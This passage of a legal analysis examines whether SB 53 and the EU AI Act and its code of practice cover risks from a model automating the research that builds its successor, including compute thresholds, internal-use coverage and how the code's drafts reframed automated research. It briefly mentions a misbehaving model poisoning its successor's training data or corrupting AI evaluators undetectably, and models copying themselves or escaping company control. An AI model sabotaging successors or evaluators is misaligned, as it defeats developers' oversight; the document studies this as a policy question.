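The objection is right about the definition but omits when the developer has to act. SB 53 ties its main checks to the use or release of a model and does not require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities during training. The developer could therefore finish B before having to tell the state anything about it.

A, by contrast, is already in use. If B's dangers count as a risk from using A, the developer has to consider them while it can still slow or redirect the research. Kwon and Casper make a similar point about policy when they call internal use "upstream" of the models that the public later receives.

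The public could wait even longer for a report on B. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In six weeks, the developer in the test case would complete research that would have taken nearly six months at its old pace. Delaney and colleagues also expect that companies may hold back models that speed up research, to avoid helping competitors. If the developer never releases B, it never has to publish a transparency report on the model.

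Even a prompt assessment of B may be unreliable if testing methods have not kept up with the research. The developer might use tests designed for weaker models, or rely on tests that A wrote. Delaney and colleagues warn that a misbehaving model could poison the training data it produces for its successor, or corrupt the AI evaluators that check the successor's work, and that this could be hard to detect. If A did either, its use would have contributed to a specific fault in B, and the legal argument would be much stronger. But the case would then involve more than acceleration, because A would not have done its work faithfully.

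These are good reasons to assess the risk early, but they do not prove that the legislature required it. The best reading is probably a middle one, under which using A creates a catastrophic risk if the developer has specific grounds to expect that B will be dangerous and that the pace of research will make a listed incident more likely. Faster research alone would not be enough, but the developer could have such grounds if early tests of B revealed a dangerous ability and the backlog of safety tests was growing.

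### A successor below the computing threshold

Both the argument and the objection assume that B is above the threshold of 10^26 computing operations for a frontier model. Outside analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded this threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Automated research could make training efficient enough that B is more capable than A but falls below the threshold.

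Under section 22757.11(i)(2), the total number of operations "shall include" computing for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". Fine-tuning is further training on selected material, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the later changes as those "applied to the model" and leaves out the word "preceding". That word makes clear that a successor built by modifying an older model takes on that model's total, unlike a successor the developer trains from scratch.

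Suppose A's training took 3 × 10^26 operations. The rule would apply to different versions of B as follows:

| How the developer makes B | Operations that count | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives A further training, using 10^25 operations | 3.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Trains B from scratch by a method that A invented, using 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | No |
| Trains B from scratch using 9 × 10^25, on text that A used 2 × 10^25 to write | 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 | Unclear |

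The third case is unclear because "shall include" may introduce an incomplete list. A regulator could argue that the computing A used to write the training text was part of the computing used to train B. The developer could reply that running A to produce text is neither a training run nor a modification of an earlier model.

The computing that A uses for the research itself is easier to classify, because none of it is part of B's original training run. This would be true even if A used 10^27 operations to run thousands of experiments and train hundreds of small trial models in search of a better method. A developer can therefore use a large amount of computing on automated research, use the results to train B with much less, and count only B's training run.

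If better code lets the same chips perform the same operations in half the time, the total count is unchanged. B falls below the threshold only if the new method needs fewer operations, and it is hard to say how likely this is for a dangerous model. Clymer and colleagues discuss rapid improvement with "little compute", by which they mean anything less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training. That could be far more than 10^26 operations.

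A version of the vetoed SB 1047 described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The first B in the table would have fallen short of that threshold, so SB 53 is stricter about successors developed from an older model.

The legislature knew that SB 53 would leave out some dangerous models. The committee's September analysis lists excluding models below the computing threshold among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. In the act's findings, legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". They appear to have been thinking of smaller companies and weaker models, not a leading developer whose best model needed less computing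 power than the one before.

The successor-model argument fails if B is not a frontier model. Even if B helped someone carry out a biological attack, the incident would not involve a frontier model in the required way, so using A would not create a catastrophic risk through B. The objection that B's development is already covered fails for the same reason. The company would still be a frontier developer because it had trained A, but it could release B without a transparency report, and SB 53 would only encourage it to report a critical safety incident involving B.

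The whistleblower provisions are the exception because they have no computing threshold. A safety employee who warned the authorities about B could therefore still use the successor-model argument to claim protection.

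## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk far more loosely than SB 53 defines catastrophic risk. It sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, and the harm doesn't have to come from a single incident. Under Article 3(65), as listed on the European Commission's page of definitions, a systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain (roughly, the companies that build on a model and the people who use their products). The impact must be due either to the models' "reach" or to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large.

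### High-impact capabilities

Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as models improve. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

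A successor that takes less compute to train is therefore less likely to fall outside the rules in Europe than in California. The version of model B that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch, and so fell outside SB 53, is well over the European threshold. Any computing that A used to write training text for B probably counts as well, because the European Commission's *Recital 111* page includes synthetic data generation in the total. Even if the new method brought B below 10^25 operations, the Commission could still designate it.

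A risk is presumably "specific to" high-impact capabilities if weaker models do not pose it. The risk from convincing spam does not meet this test, because small models can write it too. The risk from automated AI research at four times the old pace would meet it, since only the most advanced models could do that research.

### Whether reach can replace harm

The definition has an "or" between reach and negative effects, so read literally, it could cover a risk that has a large impact on the market because many people use the models, even if the effects are not negative. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) similarly describes systemic risks as arising either from a model's broad influence or from its potential for actual harm. Recital 111 also separates the two ideas, stating that a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal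 market due to its reach".

The difficulty with this reading is that Article 3(2) defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and that definition applies throughout the Act, including in Article 3(65). A translation model that 200 million Europeans used and that made trade between their countries easier would have a significant impact on the market because of its reach, but it would be odd to call this a risk. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers written while the code of practice was still in draft, describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm". Recital 111 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns which models to classify as having systemic risk, and a provider can be responsible for looking for risks before anyone has found one.

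The better reading is that a systemic risk always requires a possible harm, but the part of the definition about a model's reach does not specify what kind. A financial loss spread across millions of customers might count even if it did not affect their health, safety or rights. "Harm" in the Act must in any case be broader than the engineers' definition, which covers only damage to health, property or the environment, because Article 3(65) refers to fundamental rights and society.

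The Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* summarises a 2025 article by Theodoros Karathanasis, a research fellow there, who finds the Act's definition of systemic risk ambiguous and repetitive, with "high-impact" and "significant impact" in the same sentence. Karathanasis identifies two possible interpretations, which raise different problems about where the risk comes from and how far it must affect the EU market. The worry is that providers will exploit the ambiguity, for instance by conceding that a risk is significant but denying it is systemic.

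Carey's criticism is more basic. In finance, systemic risk usually means that one institution's failure brings down others that depend on it. Carey argues that the AI Act stretches the concept to cover a model's effects on society at large, and uses it to stand in for uncertainty about what those effects will be. This lets companies decide much of what counts as systemic risk. A provider that considers faster research harmless could therefore leave it out of its risk assessment, and the Commission would have to rely on the same vague definition to show that the provider was wrong.

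### Models that train other models

The Act's preamble refers to AI models that build others. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists risks from models "making copies of themselves" or "training other models" among those that "international approaches" have identified. The second phrase describes part of what A does in the test case, though AI research also includes designing and testing models. The recital does not explain what harm might follow, and it refers to risks from models that train others rather than treating the training itself as a risk.

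A recital gives the lawmakers' reasons for a law. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments to the Act, explains that recitals are not binding on their own, but that courts and authorities read the articles in light of them. Pistillo cites a 1989 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, which held that a recital "may cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule. Pistillo also cites later judgments, one from 2026, against using a recital to depart from the articles. Recital 110 could therefore help persuade a court that Article 3(65) covers the dangers of models that build other models, but it could not remove the article's requirement of a possible harm.

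Article 55(1)(b) places a binding duty on providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, "including their sources", that may stem from the development, marketing or use of those models. A source of risk is close to what engineers call a hazard, so the duty can apply to something that is harmless in itself.

Suppose a provider recognises a risk that its next model will help criminals to shut down hospital computers. One source of this risk is the model's skill at hacking. Another may be the pace of research, if the provider is producing models faster than it can test them. The provider would then have to reduce the risk, perhaps by hiring more testers or delaying the model, whereas SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe how they manage such risks. But the word "their" limits the European duty, because something counts as a source only if the provider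 has first identified a possible systemic risk that it contributes to.

### Acceleration alone under the definition

The test case meets the capability element. It does not meet the reach limb if "reach" means the number of people or businesses that use a model, because only the company's staff use A and B.

The remaining requirement is negative effects, and although none have occurred so far, foreseeable ones are enough. Unlike in California, the developer doesn't have to foresee a particular attack that kills more than 50 people. Under the Act, it might be enough to foresee that B will go on sale with serious weaknesses because the company had no time to find them, and that this will endanger public safety. A company that has kept its testing up to date could reasonably answer that it foresees no such danger.

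The requirement that the risk can spread across the value chain also concerns the future. A has no customers, so the risk has no chain to spread along. If the company released B, any weakness in it could affect every product built on it. Without a release, the argument would have to rely on the word "can", or on a danger that does not require customers, such as a model escaping the company's control.

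Faster AI research is not in itself a systemic risk under the Act, because speed is not a harm. It is a good candidate for a source of systemic risk, however, so the case that the Act covers it is stronger than the case under SB 53. Whether it qualifies depends on evidence about the particular company, such as how much of its testing is unfinished, what model B can do, and whether model B will be released.

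### When one company gains a lasting lead

Now suppose the company's rivals do not automate their research. After one year, the company has done four years of research at the old pace and its rivals have done one, so it is three years ahead. After two years, it is six years ahead. It then sells B across the EU. B works as advertised, and hospitals, banks and government departments switch to it. Several rivals go out of business.

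This is a much stronger case under Article 3(65). B has a significant impact on the EU market because of its reach, and a fault or price rise could affect everyone who depends on it. The lead also results from a high-impact capability, A's ability to do AI research. This element would be harder to satisfy if the lead came mainly from more money or chips.

The remaining question is whether there is a harm. The AI Act probably does not treat success itself as harmful, since losing customers to a better product is a normal part of competition, and EU competition law allows companies to hold a dominant position but prohibits them from abusing it. However, Recital 110's systemic risks include negative effects on "economic security" and events that could start a chain reaction across "an entire domain activity". If most European hospitals relied on B and it failed for a week, or the company withdrew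 it during a trade dispute, the effects could easily fit this description. This would also resemble the financial idea of systemic risk that Carey describes, in which many institutions depend on one that might fail.

The Act is probably best read as treating dependence on the leader, but not the lead itself, as a possible systemic risk. Under California law, neither would count without a qualifying incident.

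The analysis is less clear if the company never sells B but uses it to design drugs, write software and trade shares better than anyone else. Few people would use the model, but it could have an enormous effect on the market. "Their reach" could refer to the models or to their capabilities. If it refers to the capabilities, customers who buy the resulting drugs and software might count towards reach. A court might find it easier to rely on foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole", a ground that doesn't depend on how many people use the model.

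### Whether the Act covers a model used only inside a company

These provisions matter only if the Act applies to A. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

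Pistillo offers two ways around this. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Act defines it as the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity". An EU regulation on deforestation uses similar words to include use in a trader's own business. Pistillo admits that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and removes most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

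The other route, which Pistillo finds more persuasive, depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model cannot do research without access to code, chips and other tools, and a model combined with such tools is an AI system. A company that supplies a system for its own use in the EU puts that system into service. Under *Recital 97* of the Act, when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.

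Recital 97 makes an exception for a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". In its questions and answers, the Commission takes the two sentences together to mean that the exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

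This argument is vulnerable because its key step relies on a recital. If a recital cannot depart from an article, a court might refuse to use Recital 97 to add internal models to Article 2(1)(a). Pistillo replies that this would make little sense, because the Act would cover a company's internal system if it ran on a weak, specialised model but not if it ran on the company's most capable one. This is a good argument about the Act's purpose, but Pistillo also notes that lawmakers may have intended lighter duties for models than for systems.

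The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. This may mean models that researchers are still experimenting on, as the word "prototyping" suggests, but it could also mean models that do research, which would exclude A. Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used solely for these purposes, so it might not apply to A if the company also used A for other work, such as handling customer complaints.

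Two other exemptions are less of an obstacle. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing on a model or system before it goes on the market or into service. On Pistillo's reading, this covers developing B but not using A to do so, because A is already in service. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Recital 25 distinguishes this from "product-oriented" research, and Pistillo bases the distinction on the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can include improving full-scale production.

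By analogy, a small model that a company trains to study how deception arises could be exempt, but a system for making the company's chips train its next commercial model faster would not. The line is not always this clear, because research can be scientific even on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a purely scientific discovery about how models learn might later become the basis of a product. In the test case, however, A is general-purpose and is building a stronger successor, so it would be difficult to describe its sole purpose as science.

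Whether the Act applies also depends on where A and its output are used. If all the researchers who use A are in California, the company has not put it into service in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign providers of AI systems when people in the EU use the output, and Pistillo gives the example of a company sending its AI's research results to staff in Europe. But this provision refers to systems, while the duty to assess systemic risk falls on providers of models.

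The table compares the main situations, assuming that A meets the capability threshold.

| How the company uses A | If only marketed models count | On the broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sells it in the EU and also uses it for AI research | Covered | Covered |
| Uses it internally in the EU for research and other work | Not covered | Covered |
| Uses it internally in the EU for AI research alone | Not covered | Depends on the research exclusion |
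| Uses it internally, entirely outside the EU | Not covered | Probably not covered |

A company that sells the model that does its research cannot avoid the Act by arguing that the research is internal, because Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from the model's development and use as well as its sale. The dispute over whether the Act applies mainly concerns models that companies keep for themselves, which may be the most capable.

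### What the Commission has said

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 take a position between the two readings. Its *General FAQ* says that placing a model on the market includes using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. If the company plans to sell B, A's research is arguably essential to that product. If B will never be released, that argument is much weaker, but A's use could still count if it affects people's rights, for example by searching customers' private conversations for training data.

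The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission has said less about models still under development. In its earlier questions and answers, it wrote that some duties, including the one in Article 55(1)(b), apply during the development of models "intended for" the market, and promised more detail. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) found no significant explanation of this in the final guidelines. If the Commission's wording is right, a company that meant to sell B would have to assess it during development. A company with no such plans could argue that it had no duty to assess B, and could still decide to sell it later.

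The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail. The office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) warned companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act. By October, incidents at AI labs had become the first test of how the EU would enforce its rules, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

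## Sources of systemic risk in the EU code of practice

The AI Act requires providers to assess the sources of systemic risks as well as the risks themselves, but it does not list the sources. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists them and includes a model's ability to automate AI research. SB 53 has no equivalent. A company that has signed the code must therefore consider automated research in its risk assessment, but the code requires less of it for a source than for a risk. The first draft of the code classified automated research as a risk.

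### Types, nature, sources and specified risks

Appendix 1 of the chapter contains four lists:

- Appendix 1.1 sets out five broad types of risk: to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.
- Appendix 1.2 describes the nature of systemic risks. Three "essential" characteristics repeat parts of the AI Act's definition, and six "contributing" ones include high velocity and compounding.
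- Appendix 1.3 lists 37 potential sources of systemic risk. They comprise 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (ways a model tends to behave, such as deceiving people) and 13 other factors, such as the level of human oversight.
- Appendix 1.4 names the four specified risks that every signatory has to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

Suppose criminals might use a model to shut down the computers at forty hospitals. This is a risk to public health and public security. Part of the risk's nature is its speed, since the attack could spread within hours. One source is the model's skill at hacking, and another may be safeguards that are easy to remove. The risk also falls under cyber offence, one of the four specified risks.

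"Capabilities to automate AI research and development" is the eleventh of the 14 capabilities. The tenth covers a model's ability to copy itself, improve itself or modify the environment it runs in. The two overlap, but only the eleventh clearly fits the test case, in which model A builds a separate successor, B. That is certainly AI research, but it is debatable whether it counts as A improving itself.

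A capability on this list isn't necessarily dangerous. The code's glossary defines a source as a factor that "might" give rise to systemic risk, alone or in combination with others. The list also includes processing images and audio and using tools, which most commercial models can do.

### How automated research moved from one list to another

The code went through three drafts before the final version. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), independent experts prepared the first draft, which came out on 14 November 2024, and participants had two weeks to comment.

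That draft required signatories to treat six things as systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation, large-scale discrimination, and the automated use of models for AI research and development. The drafters included the last because automation could make AI development much faster, which might lead to unpredictable developments in the most capable models.

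Under this wording, acceleration alone would have qualified as a systemic risk, so the company in the test case would have had to treat its fourfold speed-up as one without first working out who might be hurt. But the item fit oddly with the rest of the list because it described a pace and uncertainty about what would follow, while most of the others described a harm or something close to one.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of the company's comments on the draft, objected that the item was "not in itself a risk or even a hazard" and was at best a risk factor for other risks. This was part of a broader complaint that the list favoured remote dangers, which a few large developers had already chosen to study, over more likely ones such as a mass outage caused by faulty AI-written code. Hugging Face has an interest here because many of its users are small developers who would find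 it harder to comply with rules about speculative risks.

Hugging Face was right on the first point under the AI Act's definition of risk. Its claim that faster research is not even a hazard is less convincing, because a speed-up that leaves too little time for testing is a potential source of harm.

Published comments in favour of the separate item are hard to find, but there is a reasonable case for it. If fast research is risky because nobody can predict what it will produce, a company that waits until it can name the harm may wait too long. But it is hard to decide what to do about such a risk once it is on the list. A company can measure how much its research has sped up, but it can't judge whether a twofold speed-up is acceptable and a tenfold one is not without some idea of what might go wrong.

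In December 2024, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) stopped listing automated research as a separate risk and placed it under "loss of human oversight", as an example of how people might become unable to oversee and control powerful AI. The draft mentioned capabilities that "could greatly accelerate" AI research only as part of that risk, but it also gave automated research its own entry among the sources of systemic risk.

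In a note on the changes, the drafters wrote that they had clarified that capabilities "are not risks in themselves", although companies should consider them when analysing risks. Hugging Face had argued something similar, but the note does not attribute the change to any of the 354 responses to the first draft. The drafters also published practical criteria for choosing the main risks, such as whether major international frameworks recognised a risk and whether a provider could meaningfully assess it. They did not explain how they had applied these criteria to automated research.

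In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) dropped the reference to speed and went back to the name "loss of control", which commenters had found clearer. The definition now included models capable of "autonomous" AI research that could lead to the unpredictable emergence of other highly capable models "without adequate risk mitigations". This shifted the concern from how quickly new models would arrive to whether they would have safeguards. "Autonomous" also suggests research with little human involvement, which is narrower than automated research in general. The drafters explained that they had focused the list on risks specific to the most advanced models, and that some of the other risks they had considered were better handled by other laws or other parts of the AI Act. They did not explain the new wording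 on AI research in their summary of the changes.

By then the public argument was about other items. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment on the third draft, still objected to the main list and described cyber offence as by far the most concrete of its four risks. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, objected instead that the list was too short because it left out discrimination, privacy and other risks to fundamental rights. The drafters were under pressure to make the list more concrete and to include harms that people already suffer, which would have made it hard to justify restoring an item that did not describe a harm.

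The final text of July 2025 mentions "AI research and development" only among the sources of systemic risk. Its definition of loss of control instead lists a model "autonomously creating or improving" other AI models or systems as one of several ways that risk may arise.

| Version | Place of automated AI research | Reference to its pace |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | A systemic risk of its own | Yes |
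| Second draft, December 2024 | Part of loss of human oversight, and a source | Yes |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Part of loss of control, if autonomous, and a source | No |
| Final code, July 2025 | A source, with a related phrase under loss of control | No |

### What a signatory must do about a source

Suppose the company in the test case has signed the code and, unlike in the original version, also sells model A in the EU. This avoids the dispute about whether the Act covers models that a company keeps for itself.

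The company first identifies risks, and the four specified risks go on its list automatically. To find any others, it starts from the five broad types and compiles risks that could stem from A and might be systemic. It then analyses the nature and sources of each and decides which are systemic.

The company stops considering acceleration alone at this point, before it has run any tests, because it looks for sources of a risk only after identifying the risk. "A makes our research four times faster" does not describe a risk to health, safety, security, rights or society until somebody adds what might follow.

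The speed-up can still enter the assessment as one cause of another risk. The company must assess cyber offence, for example, and write scenarios showing how that risk might materialise. In one scenario, A helps to produce B in six weeks, but testing takes two months. The company releases B before discovering that it can break into hospital networks, and criminals use it to do so.

Nothing in the final code clearly requires the company to write this scenario. The third draft required every scenario to include the pathway to harm and the sources of the risk, based at least on the draft's own list. The final code requires only "appropriate" scenarios. A company could write one that begins with a finished B and doesn't mention how quickly B was developed. However, its later risk modelling must still account for what the company learned when identifying risks.

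Next the company must collect information that isn't tied to one model, and the code suggests methods such as forecasting improvements in algorithms. It must also run evaluations that are relevant to the risk and match or exceed the state of the art, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. In the hospital scenario, the company would have good reason to test how well A does research and how well B hacks, but the code does not separately require it to measure how much A speeds up its work.

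The company then estimates the probability and severity of harm, using a label such as "moderate", a grid, or figures. Suppose it puts the chance of a €2 billion attack on hospitals at 0.5% if testing keeps up with research and at 2% if it does not. The speed-up then raises the expected loss from €10 million to €40 million. The company could not do the same calculation for acceleration alone, even if it had put acceleration on its list of risks. The probability that research will be faster is close to 100%, but there is no harm whose severity the company could estimate.

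Finally, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each specified risk, it must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that A has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin that accounts for changes in the sources of risk, such as improvements in capability after the assessment. This is important when research is fast, because at four times the old pace, a three-month-old assessment is as out of date as a year-old one used to be.

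The company may continue to develop, sell or use A only if it finds the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting sales, and then assess the risks again. SB 53 doesn't itself require a developer to stop using a model.

The company might object that B's hacking skills are a risk from B and don't belong in an assessment of A. The code refers to risks "stemming from the model" but does not define "stemming", so the argument resembles the one about material contribution in California. The answer matters less in Europe, because signatories also have to assess B during development. They run lighter tests at "trigger points" that they choose themselves and may define by time, computing power or stage of development.

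The code allows a company to test at fixed intervals or at each new stage of development, provided the trigger points are appropriate and the company justifies them. If research speeds up fourfold, a company that tests every three months will do as much research between tests as it used to do in a year. Tests tied to stages of development would instead become more frequent as research gets faster.

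### What the company has to report

The duty to report is broader than the duty to assess. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must prepare a report for the AI Office that describes how it has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Under the code's glossary, "including" introduces the minimum that a term requires. A signatory that has used the model to build other models must therefore report that use even if it sees no danger in it.

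The report must also give a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how more advanced models may differ from the current ones. These provisions come closest in the code to covering acceleration alone, because they apply to the use of AI in development rather than to a risk. But they do not require the company to quantify the acceleration, so it could write that its researchers use A "extensively" for coding and experiments and leave out the fourfold speed-up.

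A further measure might require more detail. The report must contain the information the AI Office needs to understand whether developing or using the model materially changes the "systemic risk landscape" in ways that affect how companies carry out the code. One example is a new model design that makes much better use of computing power. Faster research isn't among the examples, but the list isn't exhaustive. If a company's research is advancing faster than its tests, that is clearly relevant to whether its risk assessments still work.

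The report's timing limits its usefulness. In general, a signatory must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, and in the test case two years' worth of research fits between two updates. If the company never sells A, it does not have to send a report on A. The third draft included a weak measure for this case, which the final code omits. It required signatories only to consider notifying the AI Office when they used an unreleased model solely to develop another model that they intended to sell.

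### High velocity and compounding

Two of the contributing characteristics in Appendix 1.2 seem at first to describe acceleration. A risk has "high velocity" if it can materialise rapidly, potentially outpacing mitigations. It is "compounding or cascading" if it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions.

High velocity concerns how quickly a risk turns into harm, which can be unrelated to how quickly a company does research. A model that took ten years to develop could help criminals shut down a power grid in an afternoon, while fast research could produce a model whose effects on public debate take years to appear. But fast research gives another risk a higher velocity when a dangerous ability emerges so soon after the last test that the company has no safeguards ready for it.

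Compounding fits recursive self-improvement better. If model A builds model B, and B then builds a still more capable model, a fault in A could affect each later model and contribute to several different risks. The first draft came even closer to describing it, because it listed "recursive (feedback loops)" among the ways a risk might unfold. The second draft kept only compounding and cascading, and its explanation of the changes does not mention the deletion.

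Neither characteristic can make acceleration a systemic risk by itself. Both describe "the risk", so a company must identify a risk before applying them. The code also calls them contributing characteristics, and a risk must still have the three essential ones. However, a company that had identified a risk of releasing poorly tested models would find that risk much harder to dismiss as minor if its research kept outpacing its safeguards.

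Another contributing characteristic is that a risk increases with a model's capabilities. This follows Recital 110, under which, according to the European Commission, systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". If automated AI research brings more capable models sooner, it also brings the associated risks sooner. That is a reason to reassess those risks more often, but it doesn't create a new risk.

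### Precaution, forecasts and reviews

The code also contains a recital on the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify ignoring a serious danger. The recital applies to systemic risks that companies cannot yet fully assess because scientific data are missing or poor. Signatories recognise that, when identifying such risks, they should extrapolate from current adoption rates and "research and development trajectories".

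The recital reduces the evidence a company needs before it takes a possible harm seriously, which makes it harder to dismiss a risk because nothing has gone wrong so far. Suppose a company's best model made research 1.5 times faster in January, twice as fast in July and four times as fast the following January. The company should consider where this trend may lead, and whether its testers could cope with an eightfold speed-up by the summer. But the trend only indicates how much faster research may become, so the company still has to identify what harm that could cause.

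The duty to forecast has a more direct effect. For each risk that has tiers, a signatory must estimate in its safety framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It must also justify the estimate and state its assumptions. If a company expected to reach the next cyber tier in 24 months at the old pace of research, a sustained fourfold speed-up would cut that to six months. An honest forecast would have to account for the speed-up, and the AI Office has a right to see the unredacted framework.

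A company can soften the forecast by giving a range or a probability distribution, and it can say that it doesn't know whether faster research will lead to faster progress on hacking. That uncertainty may well be real, since limited computing power and experiments that take a fixed time could slow progress. Even so, of the code's provisions on safety frameworks, the one on forecasts is the most likely to make a company put its views about acceleration in writing.

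A signatory must also review its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy "has been or will be materially undermined". One example of such grounds is a material change in how the company develops models, if it is reasonably foreseeable that the change will make the risks from at least one model unacceptable. A switch from human researchers to AI agents is surely a material change, but the company in the test case could say that it does not foresee unacceptable risks.

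This does not settle the matter, because the example is only one illustration of the general test. A framework can become inadequate without any model becoming unacceptable. If a framework promises a full safety assessment within two months, and the company now produces a new model every six weeks, an assessment may be unfinished when the next model arrives. The company should then review the framework early, even if every model so far has passed.

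The annual review is less open to argument, because a signatory must carry it out whether or not anything has changed. The signatory must consider how it is developing models now and how it expects to develop them over the next 12 months. It will therefore have to examine the effect of automated research on its framework at least once a year, which in the test case means once for every four years' worth of research.

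### Recital (i) and the return to harm

If the wording of Appendix 1 is unclear, signatories should, under recital (i), interpret it in good faith in light of the AI Act's definitions of risk (the probability and severity of harm) and systemic risk (Article 3(65)). A regulator could not easily use the eleventh capability to argue that automated research is itself a systemic risk, because the capability is listed without a probability or severity of harm.

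The same recital also gives a reason for a broad reading. Signatories recognise that AI's rapid development makes it particularly important to interpret the code according to its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The AI Office could rely on this to challenge a company that listed automated research as a source of risk but did not account for it in its scenarios, tests or safety margin.

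The two halves of the recital are compatible. A purposive reading can require a company to take the speed-up seriously as a cause of harm, but it cannot make the speed-up itself count as the harm. The first draft already had a similar rule for cases of doubt, alongside the item that made automated research a systemic risk. Both could stand because the draft expressly required signatories to treat automated research as a systemic risk, which left little doubt to resolve. The final code has no equivalent instruction.

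### Whether a signatory could list acceleration as a risk to society

The four specified risks are a minimum, and under Measure 2.1(1) a signatory must also look for others. The broadest of the five types of risk is risks to society as a whole, so a company might try to list acceleration under that type.

The code does not forbid signatories from assessing more than it requires, so a company could choose to assess the risk from automated AI research. It could define that risk as "AI research outpaces society's ability to adapt", or simply as "acceleration". Severity would be hard to estimate under the second definition. The first at least suggests some harms to look for, such as governments failing to prepare for new cyberattacks.

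Whether a company *must* list such a risk depends on what it finds. A risk that results from A's research ability is specific to the most advanced models, but the company would have to list it only if it also concluded that the risk could have a significant impact on the EU market and spread at scale. If the company had a growing backlog of untested models and planned to sell them in Europe, it would struggle to justify leaving the risk out. If its testing had kept pace, it could reasonably leave the risk out. The company would not have to list acceleration alone in either case.

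The code gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their lists of risks, including risks to economic security and risks from concentration of power. This is firmer than the third draft, which listed its additional types of risk for "potential consideration". Concentration of power is especially relevant to automated research. If automated research allowed one company to move years ahead of its rivals, the company would have to consider whether the lead could give it a harmful degree of power over markets or governments, which would make the speed-up a source of that risk.

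Companies have an incentive not to add risks to their list voluntarily. Once a signatory identifies a further systemic risk, it must write scenarios for it, estimate it and decide what level is acceptable. For risks outside the specified four, it can use criteria other than capability tiers if tiers are unsuitable. For automated AI research, a sensible criterion might be that the company will not use a new model for research until its safety team has finished testing it. But the code would then require the company to stop using the model if the risk became unacceptable, while a competitor that had not listed the risk could continue.

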